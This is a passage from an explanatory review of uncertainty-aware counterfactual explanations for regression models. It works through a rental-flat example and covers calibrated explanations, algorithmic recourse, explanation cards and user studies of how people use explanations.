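So far, every flat has the same spread of errors around its prediction. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019) note in *Conformal calibrators* that most existing systems of this kind severely restrict how far the distribution can adapt to the individual case. A partial remedy is to estimate how hard each case is to predict, for example from how much the outcomes of similar cases vary, and to scale the residuals accordingly. If Anna's flat were twice as hard to predict as the other nine, its residuals would double, and its chance of renting for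 more than 1,000 without renovation would rise from 20–30% to 30–40%.

### Calibrated Explanations

Löfström and colleagues build these distributions into their factual and counterfactual rules. They replace the model's prediction with the median of the distribution, which corrects for predictions that are consistently too high or too low. They also add an interval, by default from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Nine residuals allow a two-sided interval of at most 80%. For Anna, that interval runs from 770 to 1,050 euros, with a median of 900.

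The method then changes one feature at a time and calculates a new median and interval for each changed case. For a categorical feature, it tries every other category. For a numerical feature, it chooses a threshold with a small regression tree, divides the calibration cases at that threshold, and tries the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each group. As in the classification method, factual rules subtract the average of these results from the actual median, and counterfactual rules list each result separately.

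Suppose the threshold for area is 75 m² and the percentiles for the larger flats are 80, 85 and 90 m². The table shows some of Anna's counterfactual rules.

| Change | Expected rent | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Balcony | 960 | 830 to 1,110 |
| Condition 4 | 940 | 810 to 1,090 |
| Condition 5 | 980 | 850 to 1,130 |
| Area above 75 m² | 1,035 | 905 to 1,185 |

No single renovation brings the expected rent to 1,000, but the method can combine two or three conditions in one rule, such as a balcony and condition 4.

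The factual rule for the missing balcony still has a weight of −60 euros, but now with an interval from −210 to +70. The interval reflects how wrong the prediction for the changed flat could be, not doubt about how the model uses this feature, since the rent model adds exactly 60 euros for a balcony. Even a feature that the model ignored would have an interval from −150 to +130.

Löfström and colleagues explain a predicted price of about $285,000 for a house in California. The house's northern location lowers the prediction by about $95,000, with an interval from roughly −$180,000 to −$30,000. The intervals for all the other features include zero. Under one counterfactual rule, the prediction would be about $405,000, with an interval from $340,000 to $490,000, if the median income in the area were above 6.28 (in the dataset's units).

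The conformal method's guarantee applies to the interval around the actual prediction, but it may not apply to the intervals in the rules. Löfström and colleagues explain that the changed cases are artificial and may combine values that never occur together, so the calibration data may contain no evidence about them.

### The chance of passing a threshold

A user can also ask for an explanation of the probability that the true outcome is at most some threshold, such as 1,000 euros. The conformal distribution provides this probability but no obvious interval around it, so Löfström and colleagues add a second calibration:

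1. Divide the calibration cases in half, and build the conformal distribution from the residuals of the first half.
2. Use it to calculate, for each case in the second half, the probability of an outcome at or below the threshold. Record whether the actual outcome was.
3. Fit a curve that never decreases from these probabilities to the recorded outcomes. Do this twice, once assuming that the new case is above the threshold and once assuming that it is not.
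4. Read off the new case's probability from both curves. These are the lower and upper ends of its interval, p₁ and p₂, and the single estimate is p₂ / (1 − p₁ + p₂).

If the two curves gave Anna 0.7 and 0.8, the estimate would be about 0.73. The weights in this version are changes in probability. Unlike the class "below 1,000", the probability also depends on how far the prediction is from the threshold.

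### Stability, robustness and speed

Löfström and colleagues compared their method with two common attribution methods: LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around a case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They ran each test 100 times on the Californian house prices, with 500 calibration cases. In *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) later ran similar tests on 31 datasets, with 200 calibration cases each.

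To test stability, they explained the same predictions of the same model with different random seeds. The ordinary factual rules did not vary in either test. In the threshold version, the weight of the most important feature varied by about five percentage points in the first test, because a small change in a prediction near the threshold can change the probability considerably.

To test robustness, they drew new data and trained a new model each time. The table shows standard deviations for the most important feature's weight, converted from the variances they reported, on a scale where outcomes (or probabilities) run from 0 to 1. LIME and SHAP explained calibrated predictions in both tests.

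| Method | Variation, house prices | Variation, 31 datasets (median) | Seconds, house prices | Seconds, 31 datasets (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual rules | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.27 | 0.023 |
| Factual rules, threshold version | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.025 |
| LIME | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.093 |
| SHAP | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.59 | 0.249 |

The method's weights varied more than those of LIME and SHAP in both tests, while the predictions varied by only about 0.01, which hardly supports the first paper's description of the method as robust. Löfström and colleagues reply that their explanations also include intervals, which show users the uncertainty. The comparison is also inexact, because the three methods' weights measure different things. LIME was the fastest of the four in the first test but slower than both kinds of factual rule in the second. Scaling the residuals by difficulty raised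 the time for a factual explanation in the first test from 0.27 seconds to between 1.0 and 1.85.

The 2024 paper also introduces a faster variant, whose explanations varied least after retraining (about 0.006). But low variation is not enough to make an explanation good. When this variant explains a predicted number, its weights have the same relative sizes for every case, so they reveal little about any particular flat.

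### From "counterfactual" to "alternative"

Unlike most counterfactual explanations, the counterfactual rules have no reference value and are not meant to find the smallest change. The rule for areas above 75 m² does not describe one particular flat. It gives a rent of 1,035 euros, but a flat of 76 m², which meets its condition, has a predicted rent of 954 euros.

The developers later replaced the function name "explain_counterfactual", which they call ambiguous, with "explore_alternatives", according to the release notes reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of calibrated-explanations*. They have since removed the old function from the software's main interface, according to calibrated-explanations' *v1.0.0 upgrade checklist*. *Ensured* (2024), from the same group, reserves "counterfactual" for minimal changes that alter the prediction. It distinguishes these from semifactuals, the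 largest changes that leave the prediction as it is, and superfactuals, which strengthen belief in it. All three explore alternative outcomes.

The finer distinctions depend on whether the outcome stays the same, so a predicted number needs a threshold before they can apply. With a threshold of 1,000 euros, Anna's flat is probably below it (70–80%). Lowering the condition to 2 raises this probability to 80–90%, which strengthens the outcome, as a superfactual would. Adding a balcony lowers it to 60–70%, but the outcome stays the same, as with a semifactual. Changing the area to 85 m² lowers it to 30–40%, which changes the outcome.

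### A distribution over changed inputs

Residuals concern the error in a prediction. Two other uncertainties remain even if Anna cares only about what the model returns: she may not carry out the change exactly, and another model might have been just as good a choice. Kinjo deals with both by giving every possible changed input a probability:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−λ(f(x′) − ỹ)² − d(x, x′))

The expression in brackets is the negative of the usual objective of Wachter and colleagues, so the input that minimises the objective is the mode of the distribution, its most probable point. Without the first term, the distribution would be centred on the actual input, and it would be a bell curve if d is a squared distance. The first term shifts probability towards inputs whose predictions are near the reference value.

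Kinjo calls this a generalised-Bayes account because a penalty for missing the target replaces the probability of the data used in ordinary Bayesian statistics. The probabilities do not express beliefs about an unknown fact, since they would be spread over many inputs even if the model were perfect, because many flats have a predicted rent of 1,000. The account's addition to the usual objective is a choice of rules for selecting an input from the distribution.

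One of these rules guards against imprecise execution of the suggested change. It draws candidates from the distribution, adds many small random errors to each, and calculates the squared difference between the prediction and the reference value each time. It then selects the candidate with the smallest average squared difference in its worst 10% of cases. In the earlier model, for example, the predicted rent stays at 990 euros between 80 and 95 m². Suppose 990 euros is the reference value for a planned flat. The closest flat that reaches it has 80 m², but if the builders make it 2 m² too small, the prediction drops by 18 euros. The rule would select a flat nearer the middle of the range, where such an error would not change the prediction.

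Kinjo used the simulated data and Google search data from his earlier tests to measure how often the prediction stayed close to the reference value despite random errors. In the table, "the usual objective" means direct minimisation for the simulated data and the most probable sample for the Google data.

| Data | Success, usual objective | Success, cautious rule | Distance, usual objective | Distance, cautious rule |
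|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 features | 49% | 47% | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Simulated, 10 features | 54% | 98% | 1.47 | 3.25 |
| Google, 2 features | 49% | 76% | 19.3 | 29.3 |
| Google, 10 features | 46% | 76% | 20.5 | 33.7 |

In three of the four tests, the cautious rule helped but suggested changes that were at least 50% larger. In the fourth, the simulated problem with two features, it required a larger change without helping. The Google results are better evidence than the simulated ones because they average over more than 100 months, while each simulated result comes from a single starting point.

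### Several equally good models

Models with nearly the same accuracy can make different predictions for a changed input. Kinjo therefore averages the first part of the formula, exp(−λ(f(x′) − ỹ)²), over the three most accurate models.

This average can rank an input that works in only one model above an input that nearly works in all of them. Suppose two renovations are equally close to Anna's present flat. For the first, one model predicts exactly 1,000 euros and the other two predict 940, while for the second, all three predict 990. With λ = 0.1, the first renovation gets an average of about 0.33 and the second only 0.00005, although the second seems much safer. With λ = 0.01, the averages are 0.33 and 0.37, so the order depends on λ. Kinjo acknowledges that the mixture gives no worst-case guarantee. He suggests using the largest of the models' misses instead, but leaves this for future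 work.

On the Google data with two features, the share of sampled inputs that came within about four points of the reference value was 100% without mixing and 83% with it. The 90th percentile of the squared distance from that value rose from 2.1 to 52. Kinjo considers this useful because it reveals disagreement between models that can't be seen with a single model. A user who wants protection from the disagreement would have to check the chosen input against each model separately.

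### Conformal methods built for classifiers

Most work on uncertainty in counterfactuals concerns classifiers, and some of it works only when the output is a class. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) proves that pushing a classifier's prediction as far as possible towards the desired class also minimises the prediction's uncertainty. This result does not carry over to regression, because a prediction of 1,000 euros can have any amount of uncertainty.

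Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025) already use regression in *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*. A conformal set for a two-class problem can only contain one class or both, which is a coarse measure of uncertainty, so they fit a regression model to the classifier's probability and calculate an interval for that probability. They look for counterfactuals where the interval is wide, because these teach a person most about the classifier, whereas Anna would want a narrow interval if she were about to pay for a renovation.

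In *CONFEX*, Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) accept a changed input as a reliable counterfactual only if its conformal set contains the desired class and no other. The natural counterpart for Anna is to require that the lower end of an interval be at least 1,000 euros. With her nine residuals, the lower end of a one-sided 90% interval is 130 euros below the prediction, so she would need a flat with a predicted rent of at least 1,130 euros.

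However, Bilkhoo and colleagues identify a problem that applies to regression too. The conformal guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, roughly that it could have been any one of them. A counterfactual doesn't meet this assumption, because a search selected it for its prediction. The search may even favour inputs for which the prediction is too optimistic. The even chance calculated for Anna's renovated flat therefore depends on the assumption that the model's error for that flat is like its errors for ordinary flats.

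To address this, they calibrate locally: they divide the inputs into small regions, use only the calibration cases in a candidate's region, and reject candidates too far from the centre of those cases. In a classification task with Californian housing data, this raised a plausibility score from 0.36 to 0.72 for a neural network, but the average distance from the original input rose from 0.03 to 0.21. They also ran a simulation in which they chose counterfactuals from real test cases, whose true classes they knew. Ordinary calibration fell short of the target reliability, whereas local calibration reached it or came close when the regions were small.

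This remedy doesn't require classes, so one could use the residuals of nearby flats in the same way. But a one-sided 90% bound needs at least nine calibration flats in every region, and an unusual flat may not have that many nearby. The guarantee is also an average over all the flats in a region, while the search picks one of them, so the guarantee would still be only approximate for the flat Anna is considering.

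## What a counterfactual explanation can leave out or get wrong

A counterfactual explanation only supports a claim about what the model would predict. Anna reads that a balcony and condition 4 would bring her predicted rent to 1,000 euros, which means the model would return 1,000 for such a flat. She may also conclude that she could make these changes to her own flat, or that tenants would then pay her 1,000, but the explanation doesn't support either conclusion.

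In the causal example from the first section, building a balcony takes 5 m² from the living room. A view that isn't among the model's features adds 30 euros to the real rent, so the three claims involve three different numbers.

| Question | Flat | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model return for the flat in the explanation? | 70 m², balcony, condition 4 | 1,000 |
| What does the model return for Anna's flat after the renovation? | 65 m², balcony, condition 4 | 955 |
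| What do tenants pay for the renovated flat? | 65 m², balcony, condition 4, view | 985 |

The last row assumes that the rent formula also describes what determines real rents. If well-kept flats rent for more only because they tend to be in better streets, improving a flat's condition by one grade would raise its predicted rent by 40 euros but would not change its real rent.

How much this matters depends on how the prediction is used. If a lender adopts a model's output as the credit limit, an applicant who reaches the target gets the credit, whether or not the model is right about the world. But Anna's predicted rent is a forecast, and tenants may not agree to pay it.

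### Actions instead of changed features

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that people who want a different outcome need to know which actions to take, which a list of changed feature values does not provide. In their example, a model grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then also adds $3,000 to her balance, which is enough to get the loan (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The counterfactual that changes only her salary includes a raise of $25,000, two and a half times what she needs.

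Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail because of side effects. If a team follows a counterfactual and moves its rice paddy to a higher altitude, the paddy will also be colder, and the predicted yield may not change at all.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over interventions in a structural causal model, so that the effects of each action carry through to the other features. If the unobserved noise is simply added to each equation, a feature that nobody acts on takes the value

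new value = old value + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes)

where fᵢ is the equation that produces feature i from its causes. For Anna's area, the only relevant cause is the balcony, which contributes −5 m², so the new area is 70 − 5 = 65 m². The search then looks for the cheapest actions whose full consequences reach the target.

A balcony would raise Anna's prediction by 60 euros, but the lost floor space would lower it by 45, for a net gain of 15. Even with a balcony and condition 5, the prediction is only 995 euros, so no renovation reaches 1,000. If 980 would satisfy her, she can get there by improving the condition to 5 without adding a balcony.

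Keeping the area fixed in an ordinary search does not solve the problem. Karimi and colleagues distinguish between features that a person can act on, features that change only as a result of other actions, such as a credit score, and features that cannot change at all. Anna cannot enlarge her flat, but building a balcony would shrink it. A search that holds the area at 70 m² leaves out the 5 m² that she would lose.

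Karimi and colleagues prove that copying the new values from a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also prove that, given the correct causal model, the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than the actions one would read off a counterfactual. They compared the two approaches for 50 people whom a model had classified as credit risks. Following ordinary counterfactuals would have taken 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old would have had to wait six years, when waiting one year and borrowing $800 less was enough. However, these figures depend on causal equations that they estimated by linear regression, and nobody followed the advice.

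### When the causal model is unknown

The main objection to this approach is that the true causal model is rarely known, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that anyone who uses an ordinary counterfactual as advice also makes a causal assumption, either that the features do not affect one another or that holding them fixed takes no effort. That seems right, but it leaves the problem of finding the true model unsolved.

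More data may not supply it either. Suppose that the flats in Anna's building would have between 70 and 80 m² without a balcony and between 65 and 75 m² with one, with all areas in each range equally common. A balcony might take 5 m² from every flat, or it might reverse their order, so that the smallest flat would have 75 m² with a balcony and the largest would have 65. Even if someone built balconies on randomly chosen flats, the resulting areas would have the same distribution under both hypotheses. But the predicted rent for Anna's renovated flat would be 955 euros under one and 1,045 under the other. Common sense rules out the reversal for balconies, but it is less helpful for predicting how a raise affects someone's savings.

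In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) use an example of this kind to prove that one cannot in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, whatever the amount and type of data. The exception is when the features acted on affect no others.

They propose two methods that give no guarantee and still require knowing which features affect which. One assigns probabilities to many possible equations and averages over them. The other estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the one seeking recourse. Both require the expected output to exceed the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. Suppose Anna wants to cover her costs of 950 euros, and a balcony takes 5 m² with a standard deviation of 1 m². A balcony and condition 4 then give 955 euros with a standard deviation of 9,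 which is too low if the margin is one standard deviation. Condition 5 without a balcony gives 980 euros, with no uncertainty about the area.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues work with classifiers but note that most of their reasoning also applies to regression. On simulated and partly simulated loan data, their recommendations were more reliable than those based on a single estimate of the causal equations.

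These objections do not apply to counterfactuals used to describe a model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera themselves recommend keeping them for auditing, where the aim is to find out what the model would return. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the changed case is realistic.

### Hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies several other conditions that must hold for such explanations to be useful to the people who receive them.

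**Changing one feature takes an action, which may change other features too.** An applicant who learns that she needs a higher income can change jobs or wait for a raise. Changing jobs resets her length of employment, so she may be refused the loan even though she followed the advice. Waiting increases her length of employment, so she may need a smaller raise than the explanation states. Some people may also game the model by raising a feature's value without making the intended improvement. Anna, for example, might paint over the damp patches before the inspector grades her flat.

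When changes are scaled by the spread of the data, how they compare depends on the lender's customers. One lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year of employment, while another equates the year with $10,000. Neither figure reflects the money, time or effort a particular applicant would need to make the change. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure these, but they differ from person to person.

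**Features can matter outside the decision being explained.** An explanation may recommend staying in a job longer, but a loan applicant who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job will not stay in the old one just to get a loan. Leaving features out is also risky, because if the explanation recommends a higher income without mentioning that length of employment counts, the applicant has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

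**The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.** A model is monotonic in a feature if moving the feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse. If the model isn't monotonic, a person who gets only halfway or goes too far may end up worse off than before. When the target for a predicted number is a minimum, such as "at least 1,000", monotonicity ensures that going too far does no harm. If the target is an interval, a person can overshoot it even with a monotonic model.

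The assumption of two outcomes fails in regression. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. An explanation of how to qualify for a high-interest loan is useless to her, and she may not realise that a better rate was possible. The explanation again lacks a reference value, and asking her which rate she wants would solve this problem.

Defenders of counterfactuals also have an answer to most of the other difficulties. A user can specify which features she is able to change and how difficult each change would be, or she can choose from a diverse set of counterfactuals. But Barocas and colleagues object that a provider can tailor its advice only by collecting more information about people's lives, which threatens their privacy. Offering many explanations may eventually reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret.

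A model is even harder to keep secret when it gives predicted numbers, because they reveal far more than answers such as "below 1,000". The rent model contains only four unknown numbers, three weights and a base amount of 150. If Anna knows the model's general form, she can calculate all four from her own prediction and three counterfactuals: 900 euros for her present flat, 960 with a balcony, 940 with condition 4 and 909 with an extra square metre.

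### Race and gender as features

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) argues that social categories such as race and gender often can't be changed counterfactually, and that methods that try to do so can presuppose an incoherent theory of what these categories are. If so, there may be no fact about what would have happened had a person been of another race, and results that seem to describe it can mislead. The paper offers principles for using such counterfactuals carefully rather than rejecting them altogether.

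For some of the law students, the closest counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score. Anyone can enter the new values into the neural network and read off the prediction, but it is much less clear which person those values describe. Race may have affected the student's schooling and earlier grades, yet the counterfactual leaves the grades as they were.

A defender can therefore give up the statement about the student and keep the one about the network, which is enough to show that the network's output depends on the race entered as input. That statement does not show how race affected the student's prediction overall, because some of the effect may have come through the grades.

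### Advice that outlasts the model

People need time to act on an explanation, for example by renovating a flat or saving for a loan, and organisations often retrain their models in the meantime. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) describes a bank that refuses a loan and explains what would have changed the decision. The applicant makes exactly those changes and applies again, but a retrained model refuses her. Barocas and colleagues point out that the explanations can contribute to this, because borrowers who all follow the same advice change the data on which the lender trains its next model.

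After a regression model is retrained, a counterfactual explanation can be wrong about the predicted number but still right about how much difference a change makes. Suppose rents fall and the retrained model predicts 50 euros less for every flat. If Anna has renovated, her prediction is now 950 euros instead of the 1,000 she expected, leaving aside the lost floor space. Without the renovation it would have been 850 euros, so the renovation still adds 100 euros.

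Wachter and colleagues suggest that organisations could agree by contract to provide the better outcome to anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain period. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a bank could always do so. In a sudden recession, honouring every such promise might mean making so many bad loans that the bank collapses. They suggest several ways to limit the promise:

- The bank can add all the counterfactuals it has given out to the data for retraining, together with the promised outcomes. The new model will then probably honour most of them, though not necessarily all.
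- It can state in advance when the promise lapses, for example after a certain date or if a public economic index falls too far.
- It can commit itself to a probability, such as honouring 90% of its explanations in normal times and 70% in specified bad ones.

They favour giving applicants both the stated conditions and the probability, so that applicants can decide how much to rely on the advice. Their argument depends on the bank being open, because a bank that secretly planned to break some promises would be deceiving its customers.

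Adding counterfactuals to the training data makes more sense for decisions than for forecasts. A bank can decide to grant a loan, but nobody can decide that a 70 m² flat with a balcony and condition 4 rents for 1,000 euros. Training the rent model on that figure would keep its prediction for such a flat at 1,000 euros, as the counterfactual stated, but might make that prediction wrong.

### What one counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model

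Even if the model never changes, Anna may want to draw conclusions about other flats. If the model predicts 1,000 euros for a flat with 70 m², a balcony and condition 4, she will probably assume that it predicts about the same for 71 m². Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a counterfactual does not by itself justify such a conclusion.

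They start from a set of functions that the model could be, such as all continuous functions with outputs in a certain range. Learning the prediction for Anna's flat leaves only the functions that return this prediction. Learning the explanation leaves only those for which the explanation is correct too. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set, which measures how well the functions in a set G can fit random labels:

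R(G) = average of the highest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) for any g in G

The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An explanation may rule out some functions and still be uninformative if the remaining functions can fit random labels just as well.

A counterfactual without further guarantees is not informative if the model could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth. If a continuous function fits the labels of a random sample of flats as well as possible, one can adjust it near the counterfactual flat until it is correct there, without changing its output for any flat in the sample. The counterfactual therefore does not limit what the model may do elsewhere. More counterfactuals of the same kind do not help, because one can adjust the function near each of them.

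Günther and colleagues prove this for class labels, but the argument also works for predicted numbers, whether one changes the function to predict exactly 1,000 or at least 1,000. The proof requires at least one continuous feature, so that a random sample almost never contains the counterfactual flat. If all areas were whole numbers, the sample could contain that flat, and the counterfactual would be informative, though perhaps only about flats with exactly those features.

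Additional guarantees can make a counterfactual informative:

- **A limit on the model's size.** A decision tree of limited depth has a limited number of leaves. The actual case and the counterfactual need different leaves, which leaves fewer for everything else.
- **A limit on how fast the output changes.** Suppose Anna knows that the prediction never changes by more than 9 euros per square metre. Because the flat that WhatIf found for her has a predicted rent of 1,036 euros, otherwise identical flats up to 4 m² smaller must also reach 1,000. For classifiers, Günther and colleagues have to assume that the user learns the score as well as the class, but a regression model returns the number anyway.
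- **A guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists.** If the target is "at least 1,000", every flat closer to Anna's must be below 1,000. If the target is exactly 1,000, the same is true of a model that is continuous in all its features, but not necessarily of a tree ensemble, which can jump over 1,000.

The many methods that improve a candidate step by step do not guarantee finding the closest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues state that no practical method does, but this is too sweeping, since the exact searches for tree ensembles described earlier guarantee it for their chosen distance.

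One could object that an explanation of one prediction need not reveal anything about others, since Anna asked only about her own flat. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods themselves examine the model's behaviour at other inputs, so one cannot judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. The objection has some merit if Anna can make the change exactly, but if she might end up with 69 m², she needs to know what the model predicts for flats similar to the one in the explanation.

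A counterfactual can also count as informative while telling the reader very little. A limit of 9,000 euros per square metre would make Anna's counterfactual informative, but she would learn almost nothing about a flat half a square metre larger.

### Explanation cards

A more recent paper by some of the same researchers turns these guarantees into something a layperson can read. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, start from three assumptions that people are likely to make about a counterfactual:

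- Going further in the recommended direction does no harm (monotonicity).
- The advice still works if other features change a little (stability of the counterfactual).
- The same advice works for similar people (stability around the input).

An explanation card shows how far each assumption holds. One sample card advises a German loan applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice remains valid if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks would receive the same advice. The model behind this card is a decision tree, so the limits can come directly from the tests that lead to a leaf. Other models would require a different way of finding them.

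Two theorems support the design. They show that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual is informative when it comes with a region in which either kind of stability holds, but not when neither does. Monotonicity alone does not make it informative. The theorems concern a real-valued score with a threshold, so they apply directly to the target "at least 1,000". They do not cover an exact target, for which stability would be impossible in the rent model because any change in area changes the prediction.

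Even with a threshold, stability conflicts with the search for the smallest change. With a balcony and condition 4, the prediction for Anna's flat is exactly 1,000 euros, so losing any floor space brings it below the threshold. With condition 5, the prediction is 1,040 euros, and the provider could note on the card that the advice remains valid as long as the flat keeps about 65.6 m². Anna knows that the balcony would leave her with 65 m², so she could see from the card that even this renovation falls short. The provider would not need a causal model of balconies, because Anna could supply the causal knowledge.

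Cards do not make a model simpler. If the region of stability is tiny, the card can only show that the advice is fragile. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people make the three assumptions or whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and leave both questions to user studies.

### Choosing among correct counterfactuals

A provider can mislead people with true statements. Barocas and colleagues observe that a lender may choose to explain how to reach the interest rate that is most profitable for the lender. Agreeing on a reference value limits this freedom but does not remove it. For the same 1,000 euros, a building firm could recommend the balcony and condition 4, while an estate agent could point Anna to a flat of 81.1 m². If advice covers only features that are easy to change, people may also believe they controlled a decision that depended largely on their race.

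Giving several diverse counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues propose, makes such selection harder, but the provider still chooses which ones to show. Letting users set the target and the permitted changes themselves may be a better safeguard, although this would reveal more of the model.

The model's owner can also interfere earlier, during training. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone can train a model whose counterfactuals make it look fair to an auditor even though it favours one group. The explanations became more robust when the search started from a slightly randomised input, when it could change fewer features, or when the model was simpler. The experiments involved only classifiers, but the searches studied minimise much the same objective as those for predicted numbers, so regression models are probably vulnerable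 too.

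## Experiments on how people use factual and counterfactual explanations

A correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any tests with users. Such tests may measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, or whether it improves their own decisions, and an explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on the others.

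Most of the tests also use a model with only two possible outputs, so there is only one possible foil, whereas a predicted rent would have many. The tests report effect sizes as either Cohen's d or partial η². Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside, and 0.01 is considered small and 0.14 large.

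### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to try an app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app uses the driver's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether the stomach is full. For each of 40 drivers, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw it. The counterfactual group also read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new drivers without feedback.

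| Explanation | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (8–40) | Trust (8–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app better than the control group. Warren and colleagues give d = 0.22, although their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.6. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group. People were much more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones (d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (d = 0.88), but the counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. These differences may therefore be due more to the causal explanations, which only repeated a value that participants could already see. The counterfactual explanations added a second value, which showed that John's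 limit lay between 3 and 4 units.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) made the two kinds of explanation more alike. The counterfactuals mentioned "fewer units" without giving a number, and the causal explanations mentioned "many units". In the first experiment, 177 people rated explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the output for 16 new ones. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful (partial η² = 0.11), but predicted the output equally well with either kind.

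In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would be prepared to drive. Their decisions agreed with the app slightly more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones (partial η² = 0.03). Counterfactuals were clearly better for eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations for six. Counterfactuals did better when the driver was under the limit, and causal explanations did better when the driver was over it. In both situations, the better explanation mentioned being over the limit, so mentioning the bad outcome may have mattered more than whether the explanation was counterfactual.

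In each experiment, half the participants saw the same cases relabelled as an unfamiliar problem, deciding whether a chemical is safe to handle. They predicted 56% of the outputs correctly, compared with 66% among those who saw the driving cases. In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, Celar and Byrne reversed all the outputs and explanations. Participants found these explanations less helpful for driving than for chemicals, and agreed with the app less often. Similarly, Anna would notice the error in an explanation where a balcony lowers the rent, but people without such background knowledge are unlikely to notice when an explanation is wrong.

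The preference for counterfactual wording may well extend to predicted numbers, because the sentences would have the same form. The accuracy results are harder to apply, because a guess of "over" or "under" is right half the time, while a guess at Anna's rent can be wrong by 10 euros or by 300.

### Features with few values and features with many

Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features (gender and full or empty stomach) with continuous ones (units, weight and drinking time). Between the first and second phases, participants improved on questions about gender (d = 0.50) and stomach (d = 0.39), but not about the continuous features. In the second phase, they did much better on gender than on weight or drinking time (d = 0.96 for both). The pattern was similar in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it.

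The number of different values a feature has may matter more than its type. The cases included 60 drinking times and 36 weights but only two genders, and accuracy was lower for features with more values. If the number of values does matter more, Anna should find the effect of a balcony easier to learn than the effect of area, with the five condition grades somewhere in between. This finding concerns inputs, so it is more likely to apply to regression. But a regression model also allows explanations that a yes-or-no output does not, such as "9 euros per square metre", which might make the effect of area just as easy to learn.

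### Following advice that is wrong

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, reduced an insulin dose, which is a number, to a choice between a higher and a lower dose than usual. They wanted to make the task suitable for beginners and avoid having several possible foils. Participants without diabetes imagined being patients and received advice from a made-up system, based on factors such as temperature, sleep and planned exercise. One group also received contrastive rules giving the thresholds at which the advice would change. Another received pairs of past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which the alternative had been. The third group received no explanations.

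In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who had seen rules were better at identifying the factor that decided the advice (partial η² = 0.41 for the differences among the groups). They were also more confident that they understood the system than people who had seen no explanations. But they were not significantly better at predicting its advice in new situations, and people's confidence in their understanding was unrelated to how well they did on either test.

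A second experiment, with another 45 people, tested how explanations affected decisions. The system was wrong a third of the time, and participants had already seen it make mistakes. People with explanations followed its advice more often (partial η² = 0.36) but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The increase in following advice was clear for explanations using examples but only just significant for those using rules (p = 0.049), after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one participant who had rarely followed the advice.

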